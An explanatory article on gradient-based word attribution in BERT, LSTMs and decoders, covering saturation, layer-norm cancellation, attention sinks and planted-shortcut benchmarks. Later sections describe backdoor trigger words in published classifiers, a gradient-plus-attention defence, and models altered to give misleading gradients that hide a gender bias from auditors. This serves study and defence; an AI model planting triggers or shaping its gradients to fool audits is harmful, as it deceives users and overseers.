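With a decoder, the natural target for sentiment is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative" at the last position. This equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because both include the same normalizing term, which cancels. The log-probability of "positive" alone also depends on every other possible next token, so a word could raise it just by making "terrific" less likely, without affecting the choice between "positive" and "negative".

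Nguyen tested how much the choice of target affects the scores, using integrated gradients on OLMoE's answers to 120 factual questions. The prompt tokens ranked quite differently depending on whether the target was the logit, the probability or the log-probability of the same output token. The rank correlations were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The correlation between the probability and the log-probability is low (0.47) because integrated gradients weights the points along the path differently for the two targets. At any one point, their gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for all tokens, but this factor changes along the path. Plain gradients use only one point, so they would have ranked the tokens identically. The router's jumps may also have contributed to the disagreement, so the correlations could be higher in other models.

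A decoder's input contains much more than the review. In Nguyen's experiment, the question received only 25% of the total attribution, measured in absolute values, while the system prompt received 10% and the chat's formatting tokens 36%. The remaining 29% went to the part of the answer the model had already written, which becomes input for each later token.

This last share isn't an issue if the model answers "positive" straight away. But if it first writes a paragraph about the film, its own words may get high scores, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the review mattered little. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

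One way to avoid it is to set the baseline for the words the model generated, and optionally for the instructions, to their real embeddings. These words then stay fixed along the path and score exactly zero. When Nguyen did this for the generated words, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

### What researchers use now

All three scores are still used on decoders. Zhang and colleagues present them as standard ways to find influential tokens in large language models, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes integrated gradients as widely used. The choice often depends on how much compute a score requires. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses gradient times input by default, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example.

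Some of these choices are preset in software. Inseq, a toolkit for explaining generated text, includes plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in its *gradient attribution* module. Captum, a general attribution library, has a wrapper that applies gradient methods to language models. According to *LLM Attribution Classes*, this wrapper explains the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole output.

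A user who wants to explain the difference between the model's outputs for "positive" and "negative" can compute word scores for each answer separately and subtract them. This works for gradient times input and integrated gradients if the scores haven't been rescaled. It doesn't work for gradient norms, because subtracting the norms of two gradients doesn't generally give the norm of their difference.

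Some newer methods combine gradients with other information. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) lists AttnLRP among the most advanced methods designed for large language models. AttnLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the parts of each layer, working back to the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that ordinary gradient methods are hard to apply to decoders because noise can build up over many generated tokens, and proposes Grad-ELLM, which adds attention weights to the gradients. A one-word sentiment label largely avoids this buildup of noise.

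Researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients suits large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to choose tokens, then builds vectors from them to steer a model's behaviour. It found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several slightly noisy copies of the input.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models and uses gradient norms instead. One problem it identifies is that the model can hardly distinguish the input from an empty one near a baseline of zeros. But it tests a version that takes the norm of each token's integrated-gradient vector, which loses both the sign and completeness. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds up the numbers in each vector instead, which preserves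 both. The problem near the baseline applies to both versions, but poor results with the norm don't show that the sum would do equally badly.

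## Why can the gradient miss a word that matters?

A gradient describes only very small changes, so a word can get a low score even if it matters, or a high score even if it matters little. Some causes of these errors could arise in almost any neural network, while others come from particular components of transformers.

### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose that a review contains two words of praise. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the model's score be

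f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

One word of praise is enough for the full score, so a second adds nothing. With both words present, the sum is 2, well above the cap of 1. A small change to either word's number leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Deleting one word also leaves the score at 1, while deleting both drops it to 0.

The zero gradients correctly describe the score's sensitivity to each word, and they are consistent with neither word being necessary. But the two words together produce the entire score. A word such as "a", which never affects the score, would also have a gradient of 0. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, there is no simple way to tell a saturated token from an irrelevant one.

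The ranking can also be wrong. If the review also contains a weakly positive word that adds 0.1 outside the cap, that word has a gradient of 0.1 and ranks first. Saturation in the final softmax doesn't change the ranking, since it shrinks all the scores by the same factor.

Integrated gradients works well on this example. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both numbers equal α and the score is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 over the path. Each word therefore gets 0.5, and these two values add up to the full change in the score, which is 1.

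Integrated gradients don't reliably improve results in decoders. *Jacobian Scopes* compared them with gradient times input in six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on two tasks: predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. It zeroed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct token fell. Integrated gradients did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equally well in five and clearly better in one. The paper's version takes the norm of each token's vector, which discards the sign and may explain part of the result.

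### When rescaling cancels the score

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector doubles both, so the result is the same as before. If the output f depends on a vector v only through its normalised form, then f(cv) = f(v) for every positive c. (This ignores the small constant that prevents division by zero.) Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

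v · ∇f(v) = 0

If multiplying v by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions implies that the gradient-times-input score for v is zero, however much the output depends on v.

A simpler kind of normalisation, which only divides a vector by its length, shows the cancellation. Take v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the output be the first number after the division, 3/5 = 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by the vector gives 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The product is zero because changing the length of v doesn't affect the output. The gradient isn't zero, because changing the direction of v can change the output.

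BERT normalises the sum of the token, position and sentence vectors before the first layer, so the rest of the network receives only the normalised sum. Multiplying the gradient by the whole sum should therefore give every token in every review a score of almost exactly zero.

Integrated gradients has the same problem if it moves the whole sum in a straight line from zero. Every point on that path is the same vector rescaled, so the output hardly changes except extremely close to zero, and 50 evenly spaced steps would miss nearly all of the change. Taking the gradient after this first normalisation or moving only the token vector avoids the exact cancellation.

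Using the token vector alone creates a different problem, because the score then depends partly on how training happened to divide the sum between the token and position vectors. Subtracting the same vector c from all of BERT's token vectors and adding it to all the position vectors would leave every sum, prediction and gradient g unchanged, but it would change each token's score by −c · g. In the two-number example above, "gorgeous" had the vector (2, 1), the gradient (0.3, −0.1) and a score of 0.50. If c is (2, 0), its vector becomes (0, 1) and its score becomes −0.10.

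*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed a similar dependence with images of digits. It compared two networks that gave the same outputs, the first taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the second taking the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. Plain gradients were identical in both networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed, because zero meant black in the first network and white in the second.

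These conclusions about BERT follow from the mathematics of its embedding layer and haven't been tested as an explanation of any benchmark result. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial includes an SST-2 sentence for which gradient times input gave scores with the opposite signs to those from the other methods, but it doesn't establish why.

### Conservation and relevance propagation

The same cancellation can occur deeper in the network. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined it through a property called conservation, which applies the idea of completeness to every step of a network. If one computes gradient times input for all the numbers entering a step, and again for all the numbers leaving it, the two totals should be equal. For layer normalisation, Ali and colleagues proved that

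total before = ε / (ε + variance) × total after

where ε is the small constant and the variance is that of the numbers being normalised. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total is left.

Attention also violates conservation, for a different reason. An attention step multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the words. Gradient times input can count the same product more than once, as it did for f = x₁x₂, where the scores added up to 2 although the output was 1. The size of the error depends on how the attention weights vary with the vectors they multiply, and the two are usually related because the model computes the weights from those vectors.

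The proposed fix treats the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass, then computes gradient times input as usual. In the example with v = (3, 4), it treats the divisor 5 as a constant. The output is then 0.2 times the first number, the gradient is (0.2, 0), and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. This procedure is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and takes no longer than computing an ordinary gradient.

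To test the repair, Ali and colleagues replaced every token in a review with the token for unknown words. They then restored the original tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under this probability curve, which is larger if the probability rises sooner.

| Order in which tokens return | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
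| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With constant normalisation factor | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the change to normalisation, which fits the proof that conservation fails especially badly in that step. Without any repairs, gradient times input was still far better than a random order, so it remained useful in these models despite normalisation.

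A word can influence the answer by changing where a head attends, but the repaired scores omit this effect because they are computed with the attention weights held constant.

AttnLRP extends the approach with further rules. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses several of them to compute a "robustified gradient". The half rule applies where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and gives each of them half of the credit. For x₁x₂ = 1, each factor gets 0.5. The identity rule passes a score through an activation function unchanged. Applied to the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂), it would pass the whole score of 1 back to the sum, which would then divide it equally between the two words. This matches the result from integrated gradients but needs only one backward pass. However, the robustified gradient is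 no longer a true derivative, so it doesn't describe the effect of a small change.

Ernst and colleagues cite work by Jafari and colleagues, who found that such modified gradients estimate the effects of activation patching in language models better than raw gradients do. The estimates still contain errors. Ernst and colleagues used them to find neurons that help Llama 3.2 translate English words into French, then tested a sample of the 16 highest-ranked neurons. Changing some of these neurons lowered the logit of the correct translation. The experiment tested neurons inside the network rather than input words, but it relied on the same kind of first-order estimate.

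### A different word is a long way off

The slope at a word's embedding can even have the opposite sign from the effect of removing the word. Suppose an embedding is a single number x, currently 2, and the model's score is 3x − x². Removing the word by setting x to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 0. But the slope at 2 is −1, so gradient times input gives −2, and the word appears to count against the film. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2, which gives 1, and multiplies it by the change in x to get the correct contribution of 2.

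In a real model, however, the intermediate points on this path aren't the embeddings of any words, so integrated gradients may average many slopes that are irrelevant to how the model processes text. Sanyal and Ren (2021) proposed discretised integrated gradients, which bends the path so that these points lie near the embeddings of real words.

First-order estimates can still be useful for swaps of whole words. HotFlip is a method for finding substitutions that change a model's answer, and it uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each candidate. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues applied it to a BERT sentiment classifier in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), and a single swap changed the prediction for 31.7% of SST-2 sentences. HotFlip could choose any replacement, even one that made no sense in context, so this result doesn't show how accurate the estimate is for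 natural substitutions.

Another option is to add the next term of the Taylor approximation, which depends on the function's curvature, or how fast its slope changes. In the example, the slope alone predicts that removing the word would raise the score by 2. The second derivative is −2, so the curvature term is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4. The corrected prediction is 2 − 4 = −2, which is exactly the actual change in the score.

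Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use curvature to score tokens in decoders. (The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives.) Their score for a token is

attention flow × (β × curvature + γ × masking effect)

The attention flow is the token's share of the attention that leads to the predicted position, adjusted for the length of the value vectors. The masking effect is how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the token is masked, and β and γ set the relative weight of the two terms. HETA uses only the size of the curvature, so it doesn't correct the slope's prediction as in the example, and its scores have no sign.

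By this formula, HETA would still miss both words of praise in min(1, x₁ + x₂). The function is flat around (1, 1), so its curvature there is zero, and masking either word alone doesn't change the output. HETA is also much slower than the gradient, because it needs a separate masked run for each token as well as repeated curvature calculations.

The evidence for HETA is hard to interpret. In one test, Pramanik and colleagues combined a passage from a story with a science passage that answered a question, and used two GPT models to label the important words. Their measure takes the share of attribution on important words in the science passage and subtracts the share on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four decoders, while integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. But HETA's attribution scores are never negative and add up to 1 after normalisation, so the difference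 between two shares can't exceed 1. Either the paper doesn't mention a rescaling step or the figures contain an error. The evaluation also used text-generation tasks, not sentiment classification.

### Steep slopes that lead nowhere

A function can be steep without its value changing much. Adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a model's score changes the score by at most 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 1. If a network has many such ripples, the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the effect of a larger change, and it may be quite different for a nearly identical input.

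SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input to reduce the ripples. The method comes from work on images, where maps of plain gradients are often speckled. For text, the noisy copies are again points that don't correspond to words.

SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is large. In the example with two words of praise, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input would almost never bring the sum below the cap of 1, so each word's average gradient would remain 0. With a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the inputs, the sum would fall below the cap in about 24% of the copies, and each word's average gradient would be 0.24.

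Someone who controls a model can also deliberately make its gradients misleading. Wang and colleagues combined a BERT sentiment classifier with a small second network that had large gradients for the first word but almost no effect on the prediction. The combined model made the same prediction as the original classifier for 99% of the texts. The table shows how often each method ranked the first word of an SST-2 sentence highest.

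| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (absolute value) | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate because it depends on how far the output changes between the baseline and the text, and the second network barely changed that output. But when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences.

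The same technique could hide a bias from an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons' biographies from other physicians', using data in which gender strongly predicted the profession. In the original model, gender pronouns had gradient scores 15% above the average for all tokens. In a version altered to give common function words high gradient scores, the pronouns' scores were 56% below average. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns above-average scores.

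The researchers constructed these worst cases. They show that correct predictions don't guarantee informative gradients, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces gradients this misleading. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model with several methods that are as different as possible, including ones that don't use gradients.

### Different logits, same probabilities

The gradient of a single logit can change even when the model's probabilities don't. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this quantity can be any function of the input. Adding h(x) to both the positive and the negative logit changes the gradient of each by ∇h, which could highlight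 any words, depending on the choice of h.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this with an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the logit highlighted the upper-left corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps based on the probability did not change.

For sentiment, a simple fix is to use the gradient of the difference between the positive and negative logits, because h(x) cancels. h(x) also doesn't affect the gradient of the probability or of the training loss. Ripples can still affect all of these gradients, though. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can have nearly equal losses but very different loss gradients.

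The gradients of single logits often look sensible in practice, which is puzzling if they could be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what inputs of each class typically look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. In their experiments, training that improved the implicit model also made the gradients more informative. Their experiments used only images, so the explanation may not apply to text.

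### The first token

In many decoders, the first token receives much attention regardless of its meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token in LLaMA and other widely used models often receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. This token is usually a special marker for the start of the text.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 because of softmax, so some token gets the weight even when none is useful. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as an outlet for this surplus. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this role to the first token's position, since every later token can attend to it, but it can't attend to them. Its vector is therefore the same for every review.

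A small change to this token's embedding can affect every later position through many attention heads, so we might expect its gradient to be large. *Jacobian Scopes* reports higher gradient norms for early tokens when LLaMA-3.2 continued a series of numbers, and attributes them to attention sinks. The score maps make this explanation plausible, but confirming it would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without sinks.

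Sinks might also affect the scores of the other words. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention to the start marker makes a model less sensitive to changes in individual tokens. If so, the words of the review may have smaller gradients than they would in a model without sinks.

A high score for the start marker may be right, because the model's output can depend on it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that removing the marker can badly degrade models trained to rely on it. But the marker is the same in every review, so it can't explain why the model rates one film positively and another negatively.

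Gradient scores favour certain positions in encoders too, so attention sinks in decoders can't be the only reason for such preferences. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No token or position carried any information about the label, so an unbiased method should have ranked each position highest about equally often. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, plain gradients were the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other five. For ModernBERT on sequences of commas and full stops, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token. They scored 0.66 in that case on a scale from 0 (no position bias) to 1, while integrated gradients scored 0.16.

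The pattern may be weaker when a classifier has something to learn. Kamp and colleagues also trained both encoders to recognise statements about cause and effect, and both encoders did this almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues then checked which of three sentences contained the highest-scoring token. On texts that described a cause, the most biased method was integrated gradients for BERT and a non-gradient method for ModernBERT.

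For a prompted decoder, the simplest precaution is to rank only the words of the review, leaving out the start marker and the prompt's formatting tokens. This doesn't correct any effect that attention sinks have on the review's words. A more thorough solution, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* attributes to Miller (2023), is to add a constant to the denominator of the attention softmax. A head's weights can then all be close to zero, so no token has to absorb surplus attention. But this changes the model, so it can't correct the scores of an existing one.

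## Can gradient scores find words that are known to decide the label?

Gradient scores can fail in many ways. To measure how often they fail in a trained classifier, we need texts whose deciding words are already known, and ordinary reviews don't provide this. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues therefore planted the deciding words. They trained classifiers on data in which made-up tokens determined the label of some texts, confirmed that the classifiers relied on those tokens, and checked whether each attribution method ranked them first.

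### Planting the words

The simplest shortcut uses two invented tokens, #0 and #1. The researchers picked a review at random, inserted one of the tokens at a random position, and set the label to match the token regardless of the review's sentiment, so a positive review with #0 inserted was labelled negative. They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger, and trained the classifier on the original and modified reviews together.

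The other two shortcuts each need two tokens. In the *token in context* shortcut, #0 or #1 decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the *ordered pair* shortcut, the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first decides the label. The researchers also put single special tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that a token on its own did not predict the label.

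They planted each shortcut in SST-2, in IMDB and in a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic. For each of these nine combinations, they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, and made two checks:

1. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every BERT classifier was at least 99.7% accurate and every LSTM at least 99.8%. The planted label contradicts the review about half the time, so the classifiers must have followed the shortcut even against the rest of the text.
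2. Classifiers trained without planted examples got 50% on the same texts. Nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

Planting the tokens lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the models could still classify sentiment.

### What each method found in BERT

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. For a one-token shortcut, the token must rank first. For a two-token shortcut, both tokens should rank in the top two, and a method that places only one of them there gets half a point. They also recorded how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

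Besides gradients, they tested LIME, the masking method mentioned earlier. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for many masked copies of a text and uses that model's weights as the word scores. The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2 with the one-token shortcut.

| Method | Precision | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 1 |
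| Integrated gradients of the logit, mask baseline | 0.71 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, mask baseline | 0.48 | 5 |
| Mean of the derivatives (logit) | 0.41 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 16 |

The gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, did best, and it needs only one backward pass where LIME needs thousands of runs. It also worked well on the harder shortcuts. Its precision was at least 0.96 in eight of the nine combinations and 0.87 in the other, the token in context on IMDB. In that case, the average rank was about 2, the best possible for two tokens, so the tokens it missed usually ranked just below the top. LIME's precision fell to 0.88 and 0.77 on the two-token shortcuts in SST-2, and to 0.59 for the token in context in the toxicity data.

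Gradient times input did surprisingly badly, and the average ranks give a clue to the reason. If the planted token came first in 29% of sentences and had an average rank of 17, its average rank in the other sentences must have been

(17 − 0.29 × 1) / 0.71 ≈ 23.5

An SST-2 sentence has about 20 tokens, or slightly more after BERT splits some words and adds its special tokens, so a rank of 23.5 is close to last. For IMDB, where the precision was 0.59 and the average rank 106, the same calculation gives 257, which is also near the end of a typical review. Gradient times input therefore seems to have given the planted token an extreme score in most texts, but often with the wrong sign, as if the token counted against the prediction it had caused. The mean of the derivatives shows a similar pattern. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of these scores might have worked much better.

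The cancellation caused by layer normalisation, described in the previous section, could explain the wrong signs, because the signs of scores so close to zero would depend on small remainders. It would also explain why integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations, to two decimal places, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. If rescaling v by any positive α leaves the output unchanged, then

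∇f(αv) = ∇f(v) / α

Every step along the path from zero then gives the same gradient, scaled by a factor that is equal for all tokens, so extra steps can't change the ranking. A mask baseline avoids this because the vector changes direction along the path, and it raised precision in most combinations. Bastings and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it assumes they multiplied the gradient by the whole embedding, not just the token's own part of it.

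### The LSTM reverses the ranking

The best method for BERT was not the best for the LSTM:

| Network and method | SST-2: one token | SST-2: in context | SST-2: ordered pair | IMDB: one token | IMDB: in context | IMDB: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
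| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

On two-token shortcuts, the gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5 for the LSTM, which suggests that it usually ranked one token highly and missed the other. In SST-2, finding both meant going down to rank 11 or 15 on average. Someone using these scores to debug the LSTM would probably notice #0 but miss the second token that made #0 affect the label.

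Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its layers add to a residual stream. That might explain why the gradient norm did well in BERT, but it wouldn't explain why gradient times input did so much better in the LSTM. The cancellation could explain that, since the LSTM, as they describe it, feeds its embeddings directly into the recurrent layer without normalising them.

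All these figures come from one training run and one saved model per combination, so a difference such as 0.99 against 0.98 is not meaningful. The gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large to dismiss, and the gradient norm did well in nine separately trained BERT models. But if the signs of gradient times input depend on chance differences between training runs, that method's score of 0.29 could easily have been 0.6 in another run. The researchers advise using the gradient norm to look for simple token shortcuts in BERT, but don't claim it is the best choice for other networks.

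### "Dragon" and "lizard"

The method of reducing a gradient to one number may also explain a much worse result from about the same time. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted ordinary words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In 30% of the training examples, they added "dragon" if the sentence was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. In a BERT classifier, the planted word had the highest score in only 12.1% of cases with plain gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

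They had averaged the derivatives for each token to get signed scores. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the low figures. It is probably only part of the reason, because their own version of the average found the planted token in 41 to 43% of SST-2 sentences.

The two experiments also differ in how much the classifier had to rely on the planted word. "Dragon" always matched the sentiment of its sentence, so the classifier could often get the label right from a word like "gorgeous" instead. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report checking how much the classifier relied on the planted words in this experiment. A low score for "dragon" may therefore have been correct in some sentences.

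They had far more success when they also used the training data. For each test sentence, they compared the most similar training examples with the least similar ones and looked for the word that best separated the two groups. That word was the planted one in 99.0% of cases. This method requires the training data, which someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have.

People also struggled to find planted words from gradient scores. In a small study, nine graduate students looked at misclassified IMDB reviews and tried to work out which adjectives, first names or pronouns the researchers had planted. They could also try their own texts on the model. With integrated gradients, they identified the planted words 31.6% of the time. They did so 47.0% of the time when the scores highlighted words in influential training examples.

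### Hidden trigger words

Attackers plant words too. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word is present, then publishes the model for others to use. The trigger is often a string such as "cf" or "mn" that rarely occurs in normal text, so the model appears to work properly.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use gradient norms and attention weights together to find such triggers. They score each token by

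(A − average A) × (G / average G)

where A is the total attention that the token receives, averaged over all heads and layers, and G is its gradient norm for the logit of the predicted class. The averages in the formula are over the tokens in the text. A token scores highly only if it both attracts unusual attention and has an unusually large gradient.

If the highest word score in a text exceeds a threshold, the defence changes one or two characters in that word and classifies the text again. For BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so the defence also alters about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, the threshold is the 65th percentile, so the defence alters about 35% of them.

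Das and colleagues tested three attacks that made models classify reviews as negative. The table shows what share of reviews with triggers still got the attacker's label, averaged over five runs.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% in all three attacks | 0% in all three attacks |
| DistilBERT | 0 to 2.7% | 0.2 to 9.0% |
| ALBERT | 0.2 to 20.1% | 0.1 to 6.0% |

By comparison, retraining the compromised BERT models on clean SST-2 data left all three attacks 100% successful. An attack should still work if the defence alters the wrong word, so the 0% success rates for BERT imply that the defence nearly always found the trigger. The defence did worst on ALBERT, where an attack that learns which words to substitute still succeeded 20.1% of the time. Accuracy on clean sentences was also lower in that case, at 81.5%, compared with 91 to 92% for the other defences.

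These results don't show how well the gradient norm would have done without attention. The researchers tested the two separately only on a news classification task, where the combined score stopped more attacks than either part alone. The defence may also be easier to evade than the table suggests. The researchers assume the attacker has full control over training, and such an attacker could presumably train the model to have misleading gradients, as Wang and colleagues did with a BERT sentiment classifier.

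### Why agreement with a sentiment lexicon is a different test

An easier way to test word scores is to check whether the top words are strongly positive or negative. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, using the human labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which run from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). They defined a word's importance as the distance between its label and the neutral label, 2. If annotators had labelled "terrible" very negative, its importance would be 2, while a neutral word like "the" would have an importance of 0.

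They used this measure to compare gradient norms with their own method, which calculates how far a word's embedding can move while the model's prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. In 100 test sentences, the words with the largest gradient norms had an average importance of 0.47 and those with the smallest had 0.40, so the gradient norm hardly distinguished strong words from neutral ones. The words that their own method ranked most and least important averaged 0.57 and 0.01.

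This result is compatible with the gradient norm's near-perfect results on planted tokens, because the two tests measure different things. Agreement with a lexicon is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a classifier relied on the planted token #0, a method that correctly ranked #0 first would get an importance of 0, because #0 has no sentiment, while a method that wrongly picked "terrible" could get a 2. The same problem arises with ratings such as "3 out of 10", and with neutral words like "behavior" that can change the sentiment of a sentence.

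Shi and colleagues also used a different model, a single-layer transformer trained from scratch, and removed the part of layer normalisation that divides by the standard deviation. They divided their distances by the length of each word's embedding but describe no such adjustment for the gradients, and this difference could explain part of their method's advantage.

Words that people mark as evidence for a label have the same limitation as a lexicon. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, notes that even methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often miss the words people mark. It recommends planted shortcuts because with them we know what the model relies on, which we can't learn from human judgements alone.

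### How much planted words resemble natural ones

In one respect, #0 and #1 are easier to find than the words in a real review, because the planted shortcut alone decides the label and nothing else in the text can replace it. Real reviews are full of redundancy, which reduced both gradients to zero in the earlier example of two words of praise with a capped score. The two-token shortcuts don't test for redundancy, because each requires both tokens. A fairer test would plant two tokens, either of which could decide the label by itself, and check whether the gradient norm still found them.

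The planted tokens are also new to the model. BERT learned its embedding of "gorgeous" from a huge amount of text during pretraining, but it learned about #0 only while being fine-tuned on labelled reviews. A method that is good at finding such an unusual token may be worse at finding a familiar adjective.

Ratings in IMDB reviews are a more natural case. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 reviews that contained a rating and first measured how much their BERT classifier relied on the rating. Removing it changed the predicted label in 9% of reviews, while subtracting it from 10, so that 8 became 2, changed the label in 34%. The ratings influenced many predictions but were seldom necessary. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the reviews with plain gradients and in 78% with integrated gradients. This is much better than the result for "dragon", but the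 test was easier because the number only had to rank in the top five, not first.

Even if a method reliably finds shortcuts, the words it ranks highest need not be shortcuts. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language classifiers depend less on shortcuts, computes integrated gradients, takes the norm of each token's vector, and treats the tokens with the highest norms as shortcuts. But in a review without a planted token, the top word might well be "gorgeous", which is a legitimate reason to call the review positive. The scores alone can't determine whether a word is a shortcut, because that requires a judgement about the task.

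### Planted names in a decoder

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a decoder. The closest study is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, in which Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted actors' names in IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2 to label the reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They regard earlier planted shortcuts as extreme cases, and wanted a cue that the model would use alongside the rest of the review.

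Planting names in just 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to affect the model's predictions. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor's name to 54% with the "bad" one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" one. When 1% of the training reviews had planted names, the model relied on the names almost completely and misclassified every review whose planted name pointed to the wrong label.

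To test attribution methods, the researchers took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the "bad" actor's name and one with a random name. A good method should give the "bad" actor's name a higher score, since only that name affects the prediction much. The researchers compared the absolute values of the scores, so a wrong sign couldn't count against a method. Integrated gradients separated the two kinds of names less well than LIME did.

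LIME separated the planted names from the random ones about as well as the researchers' own method, which doesn't use gradients. That method selects the attention heads that most affect the choice between the two labels, then multiplies each head's attention to a token by how much the information at that position favours one label over the other. Their method takes only one forward pass, and it left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging a name.

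Scores in a decoder can also fall on a different part of the cue. For the rating "4/10", the researchers' method scored "10" higher than "4". A decoder processes "4" without access to later tokens, so the information about whether the rating is out of 5 or out of 10 is complete only at the last token. A test that counted only "4" as correct would underrate the method.

Unlike the experiment on BERT, this one compared the scores of planted and random names across reviews and did not test whether the planted name ranked first within its review. It also left out the gradient norm, the method that had done best on BERT. The poor result for integrated gradients may not apply to decoders newer than GPT-2.

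## What happens when the highlighted words are removed or kept alone?

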